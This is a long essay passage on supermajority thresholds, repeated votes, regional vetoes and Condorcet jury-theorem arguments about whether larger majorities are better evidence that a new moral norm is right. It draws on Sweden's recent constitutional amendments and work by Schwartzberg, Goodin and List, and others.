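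Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, also limit their case to binding referendums on constitutional questions. Voters can remove a bad government at the next election, but a referendum usually settles a question for many years, and a vote to secede may settle it for good. The losers of a referendum also get no concessions, whereas parties may have to share power after an election. Qvortrup and Trueblood think the losers need a reason to accept a result they will have to live with indefinitely, and that broad support provides one. They imagine a country where 51 percent speak one language and 49 percent another, and a referendum abolishes the smaller group's language rights by 51 to 49. Every vote counts equally, but the relative size of the two groups decides the result in advance.

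They recommend a minimum turnout for all such referendums and, in divided societies, a majority in each community. Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum, for example, required a turnout of over half and a yes vote of at least 55 percent. They also argue that turnout rules make it harder for governments to manipulate referendums, noting that the Nazi regime repealed a rule requiring at least half of all registered voters to endorse a constitutional amendment. Of their arguments, this comes closest to addressing the worry about persuasion. A government that needs the support of half of all registered voters has to win over people who would otherwise stay at home, though it can still do so with misleading arguments.

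Qvortrup and Trueblood cite Australia and Switzerland to show that special requirements rarely block change. Nineteen of Australia's 24 referendums since 1945 failed, but only two because of the rule requiring a majority of states. In Switzerland, 228 of 413 proposals failed between 1866 and 2015, but only nine because they lacked a majority of cantons. These figures support that claim for double majorities but not for a 60 percent rule, which would have stopped every measure that passed in South Dakota over five years.

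Schwartzberg objects that the reasons for supermajority rules never favour one size of majority over another. Qvortrup and Trueblood accept this and reply that the right requirement depends on what a particular society needs to keep its members on an equal footing. That is reasonable advice for a country divided by language or region, but it helps less in a dispute over abortion, where the two sides are often neighbours and there are no separate communities to consult.

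### The value of waiting

People may also be unsure what they will want later. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a society that can adopt an irreversible project now or reconsider it in a second period. Each voter knows whether she would benefit from the project in the current period, but she learns whether she would benefit in the next only when it comes. Once the project is in place, a voter who benefits gains 1 − *c* per period and a voter who doesn't loses *c*, where *c* is the project's cost per person, between 0 and 1.

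Suppose the electorate is large, everyone has an even chance of benefiting in each period, and *c* is 0.8. A voter who benefits today gains 0.2 now but expects to lose 0.3 in the next period, so adopting the project leaves her 0.1 worse off overall. If this were the only vote, she would oppose it. But if a simple majority can adopt the project next time, it has about an even chance of passing, which gives her an expected loss of 0.15 if she waits. She therefore votes yes to get today's gain rather than wait for a project that may be adopted anyway. Under a two-thirds rule, the project would almost certainly fail next time, so she can safely vote no.

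With a good project, the problem is reversed. If *c* is 0.2, a voter who loses 0.2 today expects to gain 0.3 in the next period, so adopting the project is worth 0.1 to her. Under simple majority rule she votes no, because waiting is worth 0.15, an even chance of the 0.3 gain without today's loss. Under a two-thirds rule she can't count on another chance, so she votes yes along with everyone else.

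Messner and Polborn find that if costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold is between 7/11 (about 63.6 percent) and two thirds. Simple majority rule is the worst, behind even unanimity. If voters can sometimes reverse the project, a supermajority is still best, with a threshold between 7/11 and three quarters. But if the society has to decide once and for all, simple majority rule is best.

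The model is weaker evidence for a high threshold for moral change than it appears from these numbers. With more than five voters, the society would do better to hold a single simple-majority vote than to keep the option of waiting, even with the best threshold. Waiting becomes useful if the society can set a different threshold for each period, but the best combination is a low threshold in the first period and a high one in the second. The reason to raise the threshold is to stop voters from counting on the next vote or fearing it.

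Messner and Polborn also say their model fits poorly when voters are fairly sure of their future preferences, as with job quotas for particular groups. If a voter's preferences never change, simple majority rule is best. Many moral disputes are like this. Someone who opposes abortion today, for example, will probably oppose it next year. The model suits practices that few people have experienced, but it assumes that people learn about their preferences even while the project is on hold, for instance by watching other countries. Messner and Polborn contrast this with a model by the economist Bruno Strulovici, in which people learn only by trying the uncertain option. If people can find out what a norm is like only by living under it, a rule that blocks the norm also prevents them from learning about it.

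### Arguments that people can't refute

Persuasion plays little part in these arguments, but it is the subject of Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another. He decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would simply believe the professors. He uses "epistemic learned helplessness" to mean refusing to change one's mind merely because one can't refute an argument.

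Refusing to be moved by a convincing argument can be rational. Suppose you think a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, and then you read a convincing argument for it. If false claims come with convincing arguments as often as true ones do, the argument isn't evidence either way, and you should stay at 20 percent. If convincing arguments are twice as common for true claims, the odds double from 1:4 to 2:4, and you should move to 33 percent. Ignoring an argument completely makes sense only if its persuasiveness is unrelated to its truth. Alexander thinks this is the case in fields that he knows little about and that are full of deceptive arguments, and he relies on his own reasoning in most others. He thinks most people should be much more guarded, because otherwise any persuasive politician or swindler could talk them into anything.

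If a persuader, human or AI, can write an equally moving case for any norm, then a moving case is poor evidence for the norm. A person who knows this might refuse to adopt a norm because of a moving case alone, and a 60 percent rule might seem to apply the same policy to a whole electorate. Unlike private stubbornness, the rule lets citizens listen with open minds, because the law stays the same until 60 percent of voters agree to change it.

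However, a person who ignores a clever argument still relies on her own beliefs or those of experts. When a proposal falls short of a supermajority, the electorate keeps the existing law, which may reflect the views of people who died long ago. If 56 percent of voters now reject that law, it doesn't represent what most of them believed before the vote.

A threshold also can't single out suspicious arguments, as Alexander's policy is meant to, because ballots don't record what convinced the voters. And if voters are already wary of clever arguments, the 56 percent who want the change have overcome that wariness, so a high threshold counts it twice.

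Alexander is glad that some people never learn this kind of helplessness. They are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can notice that something everyone takes for granted is wrong and make others willing to consider that possibility. Under a supermajority rule, such people can still argue their case, but they have to convince more people. The comparison between a person and an electorate gives a society some reason to be slow to act on unfamiliar arguments, but not to make its existing norms permanently harder to replace.

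### How sure a society needs to be

The premise that wrongful change is worse than wrongful inaction can be made exact. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed norm is right. Let *A* be the harm done by adopting it if it is wrong, and *R* the harm done by rejecting it if it is right. Adopting the norm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pR*. Adopting it is better when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, which is the same as

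*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

| Harm of wrongly adopting (*A*) | Harm of wrongly rejecting (*R*) | Probability needed to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Over 50% |
| 30 | 10 | Over 75% |
| 90 | 10 | Over 90% |
| 10 | 90 | Over 10% |

Suppose wrongly adopting a new norm and wrongly rejecting one each do one unit of harm a year. If the norm goes into a constitution, a wrongful adoption might last 30 years, while campaigners could overturn a wrongful rejection in 10. The society should then be more than 75 percent sure the norm is right before adopting it. This is the best argument for caution about entrenched norms, because it doesn't assume that the old norm is morally better. But a high threshold also makes wrongful rejections last longer. If campaigners needed 30 years to reach it, the two mistakes would be equally harmful and the required probability would fall to 50 percent.

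It is tempting to conclude that a society that needs to be 75 percent sure should require 75 percent of the vote. But a probability that a norm is right and a share of the vote are different quantities, and turning one into the other takes assumptions about how reliable the voters are. Goodin and List give a formula for a simple case. Voters judge independently, each has the same probability *q* of being right, and before the vote both options are equally likely to be correct. To be more than *c* sure that the winning side is right, where *c* now stands for the required probability, the society needs a lead of more than

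log(1/*c* − 1) / log(1/*q* − 1)

votes. If each voter is right 51 percent of the time and the society wants to be 75 percent sure, the formula gives 27.5, so a lead of 28 is enough. Among 100 voters that means winning 64 to 36. Among 1,000 it means 514 to 486, and among a million it means 500,014 to 499,986, which is barely over half.

A 64 percent majority in a small group thus warrants the same confidence as a tiny majority in a large one. Real voters share newspapers, churches and friends, so a national vote doesn't support such precise conclusions. The error-cost argument can't yield a particular threshold until we know whether large majorities are more likely to be right, which is a separate question.

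### Where 64 percent comes from

There is a principled argument for a 64 percent threshold, though it has nothing to do with errors. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, the economists Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) asked how large a majority would have to be to prevent the cycles that can arise with three or more options. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) extended the result to a wider range of electorates. They prove that, under certain conditions, the favourite policy of the mean voter, whose position is the average of all the voters' positions, can't lose to any other if a rival needs 64 percent to replace it.

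To see where the 64 percent figure comes from, suppose each point in a triangle is a possible policy, such as a combination of a time limit for abortion and a level of public funding. Voters' ideal policies are spread evenly over the triangle, and everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal. The mean voter's favourite is the triangle's centre of gravity. A rival policy wins the voters who are closer to it than to the centre, and they all lie on one side of a line, with the centre on the other. The most unequal split that a line through the centre can make is 5/9 to 4/9, when the line runs parallel to one of the sides, so no rival can win more than about 56 percent of the vote. With three dimensions of policy, the limit is about 58 percent. As the number of dimensions grows, the limit approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2 percent, so no rival can reach 64 percent in any number of dimensions.

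The conditions require, roughly, that opinion forms a single cluster that thins out towards the edges. If voters instead form three equal camps at the corners of an equilateral triangle, any two camps prefer the midpoint between them to the centre, which is the mean voter's favourite. Together they have 67 percent of the vote, so they can defeat the centre even under a 64 percent rule. Moral disputes that split people into camps may therefore fall outside the theorem.

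A yes-or-no vote can't produce a cycle, so it doesn't need this protection. The theorem also supports protecting the policy at the centre of opinion, while a supermajority rule protects whatever is already law, even if most people consider it extreme. Caplin and Nalebuff's 64 percent and Messner and Polborn's 63.6 percent are solutions to different problems, neither of which involves persuasion, and the figures are close only by coincidence.

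### Favouring the status quo on purpose

A supermajority rule may look like status quo bias written into law. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines this bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. The paper cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, who chose among the same kinds of packages of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had and only 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3 percent preferred what they had and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service.

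The bias in a supermajority rule is different because it is part of a procedure rather than a mistake in someone's judgement. Voters could consider two norms equally good and still decide, for reasons they can defend, to change the law only when a large majority agrees. But the two biases can add up. Suppose 62 voters in 100 would support a new norm on its merits, and habit turns four of them against it. The norm would still pass by simple majority with 58 votes but fail under a 60 percent rule. Anyone who defends the rule as a cure for hasty change should allow for the caution voters already have.

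Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If people think it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, they should explain why the present level is best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias. The test applies to voting thresholds. Someone who defends an existing 60 percent rule against both 50 and 70 has to explain what is special about 60. Simple majority rule is easier to justify under this test because it is the lowest workable threshold.

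The test can also be adapted to the norms themselves. Suppose a country already had the new norm and campaigners wanted to bring back the old one. If a supporter of the 60 percent rule wouldn't require them to win 60 percent, she favours the old norm itself, and the rule gives that norm an advantage. If she would require it, she favours whichever norm is in force and needs a reason for doing so.

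Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be reasons to resist change. Switching to a better arrangement can be disruptive, which helps explain America's reluctance to adopt metric units, and the possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. They also consider the argument that evolution has already found the best level of some human trait. People sometimes defend old moral norms in a similar way, because the norms have survived for so long. Bostrom and Ord reply that circumstances change, trial and error can miss better solutions, and the traits that survive aren't always good for those who have them. A norm may likewise have lasted because it suited powerful people.

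To separate transition costs from the merits, Bostrom and Ord imagine that poison in the water supply reduces everyone's intelligence and a permanent treatment restores it. When the poison later disappears, people will become cleverer than they were at the start unless they do something to prevent it. Almost nobody would add more poison, which suggests that people don't object to higher intelligence itself. A similar test for a moral norm would be an old law that lapses through an oversight, leaving the country without it for ten years. If few people would then bother to restore the law, their earlier objection to repealing it was probably about the disruption. That may justify a careful transition, but not keeping the old law indefinitely.

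Brian Barry, quoted by Goodin and List, objects to supermajority rules because the status quo couldn't win the required majority either. Rae made the same point about unanimity. If a vote splits 56 to 44 under a 60 percent rule, the new norm fails for having too little support, and the old norm stays with even less. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a norm needs broad agreement before it can bind everyone, because the old norm binds everyone too. Someone who defends the rule by comparing the harm from each kind of error can concede that the old norm lacks broad agreement, but answer that wrongly replacing it would be worse than wrongly keeping it. This answer is consistent, but it only works for norms where wrongful replacement really would be worse.

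### A harmful norm and a new question

Suppose a law lets the state sterilise people whom officials judge unfit to have children. If the law is wrong, it does grave and often permanent harm every year it remains in force. If wrongly keeping it would do 90 units of harm and wrongly repealing it would do 10, then by the formula above, the society should repeal it if there is more than a 10 percent chance that repeal is right. A rule requiring 60 percent for any change wrongly puts the burden on supporters of repeal. Under the prudential argument, keeping the law should require strong support instead.

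A defender of high thresholds could exempt laws that violate basic rights, which would be a better use of Przeworski's first ground. But voters often disagree about which laws those are. An opponent of legal abortion may think that wrongly allowing it is nine times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, and a supporter may think the reverse. The opponent would then require a 90 percent probability that legalising it is right, while the supporter would require only 10 percent. If the society gives both estimates equal weight, the two errors count as equally bad and the required probability is 50 percent. A general threshold can't avoid this disagreement, because it favours the estimate of whichever side already has the law it wants.

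On new questions, a supermajority rule also lets whoever writes the ballot question decide which side has the advantage. Bostrom and Ord imagine a safe and affordable genetic treatment that makes people more intelligent. Before it exists, nobody uses it, but there may also be no law against it. If the vote is on permitting the treatment and permission needs 60 percent, 56 percent support is too little and the treatment stays unavailable. If the vote is on banning it and a ban needs 60 percent, the same voters leave it available, because only 44 percent want a ban.

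Even a rule that leaves a matter undecided can favour someone. Goodin and List describe Ukraine's parliamentary elections of 1994, in which a candidate needed the support of more than half of all registered voters to win. Turnout was low, many seats stayed empty, and the Communist Party and the old ruling elite benefited. Goodin and List add that a federation such as the European Union may have no single status quo, because each member state has its own law. Barry thinks a simple majority should decide where there is no good reason for a presumption either way.

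Supporters of a higher bar could reply that there should be a presumption against some new practices because nobody can undo their effects. An inherited genetic change, for example, may be impossible to remove from later generations. This is probably the most defensible form of their argument, but it favours the option that is easier to reverse, which isn't always the older one. A country that abolishes the death penalty can later restore it, but executions are permanent, so a 60 percent rule for abolition would protect the irreversible choice.

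## The case for slowing change without giving a minority a veto

Supporters of the third position also worry about hasty or manipulated votes, but they want the delay that a high threshold creates without the veto it gives a minority. They would require a majority to show that it still holds its view at a later date, or that it exists in more than one part of the country. Schwartzberg defends a version of this view in *Counting the Many*, starting from the history of voting.

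### From acclamation to counted votes

In early Greek assemblies, the crowd shouted its approval, and only a small elite, thought to have better judgement, had their votes counted. Democratic Athens also counted the votes of ordinary citizens, at least for some decisions. The Greeks still used acclamation to display a shared commitment, because a shout doesn't reveal how many people disagree. Schwartzberg calls the dissenters revealed by a count an "enumerated minority".

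Supermajority rules began as a replacement for unanimity. Medieval cardinals expected the Holy Spirit to lead them all to the true pope. In his New Republic review, *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, Vermeule explains that the church came to accept that fallible men might fail to recognise him and hold out against the rest. A two-thirds rule made decisions easier by letting the others go ahead. Modern constitutions use the same device to make decisions harder than they would be under simple majority rule.

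This history doesn't refute modern supermajority rules, because an old rule can acquire a good new purpose. Schwartzberg argues that citizens who count one another's votes already treat each person's judgement as worth having. If 41 of them then defeat 59, everyone can see from the count that the smaller group prevailed, which Schwartzberg considers an affront to the dignity of the larger group.

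She has a related doubt about whether high thresholds produce consensus. In the acclamatory sense, consensus means a community expressing a single view. A vote of 62 to 38 passes under a 60 percent rule, but it also shows exactly how many people disagree.

A supermajority threshold also doesn't reliably protect vulnerable minorities. Under a 60 percent rule, any 41 voters in 100 can block a change, while a persecuted group of five needs 36 allies to do so. In Bullock and Long's *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg*, Schwartzberg suggests giving such a group a veto over a limited set of decisions, such as those about an Indigenous people's water rights. She also accepts that juries may need a supermajority to convict, and that a few civil and political rights may deserve extra protection because they safeguard people's capacity for critical judgement. If those rights include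 free speech, protecting them matters for persuasion, because people can't answer a misleading campaign if the law silences them.

For most other constitutional questions, she proposes what she calls complex majoritarianism. More than half of the votes is enough, but the majority may have to wait, win again after an interval, or win in several bodies.

The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, rightly objects that these rules also favour the status quo. A new norm that has to win two votes is at a disadvantage against an old one that has to win only one. If each vote were an independent coin toss, the new norm would pass one time in four. But while repeated votes hold back majorities that don't last, a steady majority of 56 percent wins both votes. A 60 percent threshold would stop that majority every time.

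Posner also points out that clubs, companies and charities freely choose supermajority rules. This is some evidence that people find the rules useful, though a member who dislikes a club's rules can usually leave, and escaping a country's laws is much harder.

### Two votes with an election between them

Sweden has long used a simple form of double vote for constitutional amendments. According to ConstitutionNet, a simple majority of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, first adopts the amendment as pending. Voters then elect a new Riksdag, which can make the identical text final by another simple majority. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* gives the purpose as time to reflect and think through the consequences. One third of the members can also call a referendum on the pending amendment, held on election day, so a minority can put the amendment to the voters but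 cannot overrule them.

Under this procedure, opponents in the minority can block a change only by becoming the majority by the second vote. The procedure therefore works best against persuasion that wears off, whether or not that persuasion produced a large majority at first.

| Support at first vote | Support at second vote | One vote at 60 percent | Two simple-majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
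| 56 | 56 | Fails | Passes |
| 56 | 49 | Fails | Fails |
| 63 | 49 | Passes | Fails |
| 63 | 63 | Passes | Passes |

In the third row, a campaign wins 63 percent on voting day, and then most of its effect fades. The change passes under a 60 percent rule but fails if a second vote is required. How often this happens depends on how long persuasion lasts.

The length of the wait between the two votes depends on the electoral calendar. *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* (Karpmyr, 2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 the Riksdag gave final approval to an amendment on dismissing parliamentary ombudsmen, first approved in June 2023, and to one on Holocaust denial, first approved in May 2024. A week later it made abortion a constitutional right. It had first voted on that amendment on 20 May, less than six months earlier, according to *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion,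 citizenship and freedom of association* (Riksdag, 2026). A government can therefore shorten the time for reconsideration by holding the first vote shortly before an election.

An election is also an imprecise test of opinion on one norm. The proposal that protected abortion also allowed laws to strip some dual citizens of Swedish citizenship and to restrict criminal associations. A voter who liked one part and disliked another could not express that at the election, and probably also cared about taxes and hospitals.

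Belgium's experience shows that an election can stop an amendment. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* describes how a coalition of Catholics and Socialists proposed reforms in the 1960s to ease tension between French and Dutch speakers. The reforms passed their first vote in 1965, but in the election that followed, the coalition lost the two-thirds majority Belgium requires for the second vote. The Liberals, who opposed the reforms, replaced the Socialists in government, and the second vote never took place. A new government completed a major reform in December 1970. Politicians can still avoid this delay if they can change the rules that impose it. Belgian politicians later did so by exempting a list of reforms from the election requirement for the parliament elected in 2010.

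A double vote, held once before and once after an election, can also restrain a party that a high threshold would not. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (Levitsky and Ziblatt 2025) describes how the Hungarian party Fidesz won a parliamentary supermajority in 2010 and used it to impose a new constitution. If Hungary had required a second vote after the next election, Fidesz would have had to wait and win again. But Fidesz also rewrote campaign and media laws to its own advantage, and a government that can do that may shape the election meant to check it. Levitsky and Ziblatt oppose minority vetoes over ordinary laws, but for basic rights and democratic procedures they accept either a two-thirds rule in two chambers or approval by two successive parliaments.

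### Sweden raises its second bar

Sweden has decided to give a minority a veto over constitutional amendments. From 1 April 2027, the first vote will need at least half of all members and the second at least two thirds (Riksdag, *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)*, 2026). The final vote on this change was 284 to 61 (Teige, *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards*, 2026). The votes against came from the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party that had asked for a referendum on the change, which the Riksdag had rejected.

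The amendment would have met the two-thirds requirement it introduces, which is 233 of the Riksdag's 349 members. In future, 117 members will be able to block an amendment at the second vote, even by being absent, because the threshold is based on all members, not just those voting.

The reform addresses a weakness in the old rule. The Conservative points out that any government that won two elections in a row could rewrite the constitution. A persuader who can keep a majority together for one electoral term can therefore win both votes. But the new rule also blocks a stable majority of 60 percent, however many elections it wins.

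The timing gives the recent amendments an advantage. Adding abortion rights and the new power to withdraw citizenship to the constitution required only simple majorities, but from April, removing them will require two thirds in the second vote.

The other Nordic countries also normally hold an election before the final vote on a constitutional amendment. Norway and Finland already require two thirds in that vote, and Denmark adds a referendum. Sweden's old rule was the purest example of delay without a minority veto, but the Swedish parliament found it too weak.

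### A fixed waiting period

A legislature could fix the interval between votes so that the delay doesn't depend on when elections fall. It might pass a bill, wait a year and vote again, requiring only a simple majority each time. Opponents would know how long they had to change people's minds, and a minority could delay the bill for no more than a year.

The problem with requiring a second vote is that the same people vote both times. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* doesn't discuss repeated votes within one parliament, on the grounds that the second majority will be much like the first. Members who have publicly committed to a position have little reason to switch, especially if their party tells them how to vote. A fixed wait should work better in referendums, where voters can change their minds privately. It could stop a campaign whose effects fade within the year, but not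 one whose effects last or that starts again before the second vote.

A waiting period has less effect without a second vote. If a law comes into force a year after it passes, opponents have time to campaign, but they still have to get a repeal onto the agenda.

Britain replaced a veto with a waiting period. The Parliament Act of 1911 ended the unelected House of Lords' power to block most legislation and left it only the power to delay. Levitsky and Ziblatt quote Lord Lansdowne's warning at the time that no institution, including the Crown and the Church, would be safe from the majority. The Act greatly weakened the Lords, but it shows that a second chamber can make a majority reconsider a bill without being able to block it.

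### Support spread across regions or groups

The persuasion that worries people may also target one place or community. A double-majority rule like Australia's can stop such a campaign. Suppose a new norm needs a national majority and a majority in three of four regions, each with 25 voters. A campaign that wins all 25 votes in one region, 13 in another and 9 in each of the other two has 56 of the 100 votes, but it fails because it has a majority in only two regions.

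This filter offers no protection against a persuader who reaches every region equally well, as one using a language model to write to each voter might. It also creates a new veto, because thirteen opponents in each of two regions can defeat a norm that the other 74 voters support, for as long as they keep their numbers. Those 26 opponents are a much smaller blocking minority than the 41 needed under a 60 percent rule, and a persuader defending the old norm can focus on their two regions and ignore the other half of the country.

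Schwartzberg includes majorities of states among her examples of complex majoritarianism, which seems in tension with her case against minority vetoes. Vermeule's review suggests one defence, that indirect constraints such as checks and balances can have the same effect as a supermajority rule while making it less obvious to the larger group that it has lost to the smaller. This may reduce the insult, but the 74 voters still don't get the law they voted for.

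Vetoes for groups also have a bad history in the United States. John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and defender of slavery, argued in the first half of the nineteenth century that a national majority should not be able to act alone. He wanted a "concurrent majority", in which each major interest in the country could block the others, mainly to protect the slaveholding states. Enslaved people had far more at stake than anyone else, but they had no vote, so the veto would have belonged to their enslavers. Levitsky and Ziblatt cite Schwartzberg's observation that limits on majorities have often benefited powerful groups, including slaveholders and later the defenders of racial segregation.

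Calhoun's example doesn't discredit every group veto. Belgium's 1970 reform required a special concurrent majority for laws on a limited list of subjects concerning relations between its language communities, and people on both sides could vote. Schwartzberg's targeted vetoes are narrower still, but they require agreement on which group is vulnerable and which decisions threaten it. On abortion, one side would name women with unwanted pregnancies and the other would name the unborn, so people would have to settle the moral dispute before they could choose who gets the veto.

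### When neither side reaches the bar

Goodin and List propose a symmetrical special-majority rule, under which the old norm needs the same high share of votes as the new one. If each side needs 60 votes in 100, any 41 voters can prevent a national decision as long as they vote together, but they can't make the old norm win. Like an ordinary 60 percent rule, this rule stops narrow victories whether the persuasion behind them is short-lived or lasting, and spread out or concentrated. When neither side reaches 60 votes, the outcome depends on who decides instead.

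One of Goodin and List's answers is to let lower levels of government decide. They take the idea from appeal courts, where an even split among the judges leaves the lower court's ruling in place. This rule defers to another decision-maker rather than favouring a particular outcome. In 1997 the US Supreme Court similarly left physician-assisted suicide to the states, neither recognising a constitutional right to it nor forbidding it.

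Leaving a question to the regions can work where they can tolerate different laws. But a persuader who falls short of a national supermajority can move to whichever regions are easiest to win, and if those regions decide by simple majority, the supermajority rule no longer slows change there. Goodin and List accept that leaving a question open at one level only moves the real decision elsewhere.

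Their other answer is to let judges draw out the implications of what the legislature has already agreed. If legislators accept that people have a certain right, and that the right implies a permission, a court could declare the permission to be law. With three connected propositions, Goodin and List require more than two thirds for each premise. They prove that there can't then be an equally large majority against the conclusion. In a legislature of 100, the worst case looks like this:

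| Members | The dying may choose how they die | If so, doctors may help them | Doctors may help them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 33 | No | Yes | No |
| Total in favour | 67 | 67 | 34 |

Both premises have 67 votes, so at least 34 members must accept both, and therefore the conclusion. At most 66 can reject it, one short of the 67 needed. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak, because a court could legalise assisted dying against the wishes of 66 legislators out of 100. Longer chains of reasoning need larger majorities, such as seven eighths for eight propositions, so the method suits only simple inferences. It also gives persuaders a reason to campaign for an attractive general principle and leave its unpopular consequences to the judges.

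### The cost of waiting, and who can afford it

Any delay prolongs the harm of a bad norm. If an old marriage law prevents 1,000 people a year from marrying, a wait as long as the one for Sweden's ombudsman amendment would affect about 3,400 people, while a wait as long as the one for its abortion amendment would affect fewer than 500. Some of those who wait never benefit from the change. Rae, whom Goodin and List quote, challenges anyone to find a way to postpone a decision on the legality of abortion that they could explain to a pregnant woman.

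Defenders of delay can reply that a supermajority rule may impose the same harm with no end date. A delay rule can also specify which norm applies during the wait. France's 1974 abortion law took effect on a trial basis, so women could use it and legislators could see how it worked before they voted again. Applying the new norm during the wait makes sense when the old norm is doing serious harm and the new one is easy to reverse. When the new norm permits something irreversible, such as executions, it is safer to hold the second vote before the norm takes effect.

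Delay also favours people who can afford to keep campaigning. A rich organisation can pay for advertising before both votes, while volunteers who spent their savings on the first may have nothing left for the second. Language models could narrow this gap by making campaigns cheaper for everyone, but they would also help persuaders renew effects that would otherwise fade. Defenders of the old norm also have an advantage when a change must pass two votes, because they need to win only one. They can learn from the first vote which arguments moved people, then spend their whole budget on the second.

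Schwartzberg gives Bullock and Long a reason to worry less about mistakes in either direction. If laws were easier to revisit, each decision would matter less and the parties might fight over it less bitterly. This supports keeping the wait short and making it no slower to repeal a norm than to adopt one.

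## Whether a larger majority is better evidence that a moral claim is right

Unlike a second vote, a supermajority rule tests only how large a majority is, not whether it lasts. The case for the rule as a safeguard against moral error therefore depends on large majorities being right more often than small ones. Among the same 100 voters, 60 votes for a new norm seem to be better evidence than 51 that the norm is right. The mathematics of juries supports this comparison, but it gives surprisingly little support to a 60 percent threshold.

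### What the jury model assumes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first theorem about the reliability of majorities in 1785. The usual modern version of his jury theorem assumes the same kind of voters as Goodin and List's formula for the required lead. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one of two answers, whichever it is, and this probability, called the voter's competence, is above one half. Voters also judge independently, which means that once you know the correct answer, one person's vote tells you nothing more about another's. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the more people vote, and its reliability approaches certainty. If each voter is right 51 percent of the time, the majority among 101 voters is right about 58 percent of the time, and the majority among 10,001 about 98 percent.

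The model applies to a moral question only if the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that this condition is weaker than it sounds. Someone who thinks people construct moral facts through social agreement can also use the model, as long as the agreement came before the vote. For example, a society that already accepts equal treatment of the sexes might vote on whether an old marriage law violates it. But if a moral question has no correct answer, a large majority is evidence only of what people want. In practice, some voters may also vote for what they think is right and others for what would suit them, and the tally mixes the two.

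### Why only the lead counts

Suppose *h* people vote for a new norm and *k* vote against it, so that its lead is *m* = *h* − *k*. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, proves that

odds that the norm is right after the vote = odds before the vote × (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵐ.

Each vote in favour multiplies the odds that the claim is right by *p* / (1 − *p*), and each vote against divides them by the same number. Opposing votes cancel in pairs, so only the size of the lead affects the odds. If *p* is 0.51, each vote in the lead multiplies the odds by about 1.04, and a lead of 20 multiplies them by about 2.23. Starting from even odds, a lead of 20 raises the probability that the claim is right to 0.69.

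| Votes for and against | Share in favour | Lead | Probability that the norm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 2 | 0.52 |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 20 | 0.69 |
| 5,010 to 4,990 | 50.1% | 20 | 0.69 |
| 5,100 to 4,900 | 51% | 200 | 0.9997 |

As in Goodin and List's examples, the proportion adds no evidence beyond the size of the lead. People can still disagree about the result because they start from different odds. Someone who gave the new norm only a 25 percent chance of being right would raise that to about 43 percent after a lead of 20, and would still think it probably wrong.

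Constitutions nevertheless state their thresholds as proportions. *What is special about the proportion?* (List 2003) gives the example of the American rule that three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment. The rule required a lead of 7 states when there were 13 (10 to 3), and requires a lead of 26 now that there are 50 (38 to 12). Condorcet's model does not explain why the required lead should have grown if the aim is a fixed level of confidence.

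A proportional threshold can also make a large electorate worse than a small one at adopting norms that are right. Suppose adoption requires 60 percent of the vote, each voter is right 55 percent of the time, and the new norm is right. With 100 voters, the norm reaches 60 votes about 18 percent of the time. With 1,000 voters, it almost always wins about 550 votes, so it reaches 600 less than 0.1 percent of the time, although it wins a simple majority more than 99.9 percent of the time. List proves more generally that if each voter's chance of being right is above one half but below the required share, the chance of adopting a norm that is right falls towards zero as the electorate grows.

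List accepts that there may be other reasons to require a certain proportion of votes, such as protecting minorities or ensuring that many people endorse a decision. These reasons apply whether or not broad support is evidence of truth.

### When the proportion does matter

Real elections don't fit the simple model well. If 10,000 independent voters were each right 51 percent of the time, the winning side would almost never get more than 53 percent of the vote. A 60 to 40 result in a large electorate therefore suggests that voters are right more often than that, or that their votes aren't independent. Under different assumptions, the proportion of votes a side wins can be evidence of whether it is right.

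Voters may become less competent as the electorate grows, perhaps because people put less effort into a decision when their own vote matters less. List shows that the proportion alone determines how confident we should be in the majority only if competence, each voter's probability of being right, is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*/*n*)) for *n* voters and some positive constant *c*. If *c* is 10, a 60 percent majority has a 0.88 probability of being right in an electorate of any size, and a 51 percent majority has a 0.55 probability. But competence is then about 0.70 with 12 voters, 0.525 with 100 and barely above 0.5 with a million. Among a million voters, the right answer's expected lead is only about five votes, so the majority is barely more likely to be right than wrong, and a 60 percent majority almost never occurs. The jury theorem therefore fails under the only pattern of competence that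 makes the proportion decisive, and there is no evidence that real voters follow that pattern.

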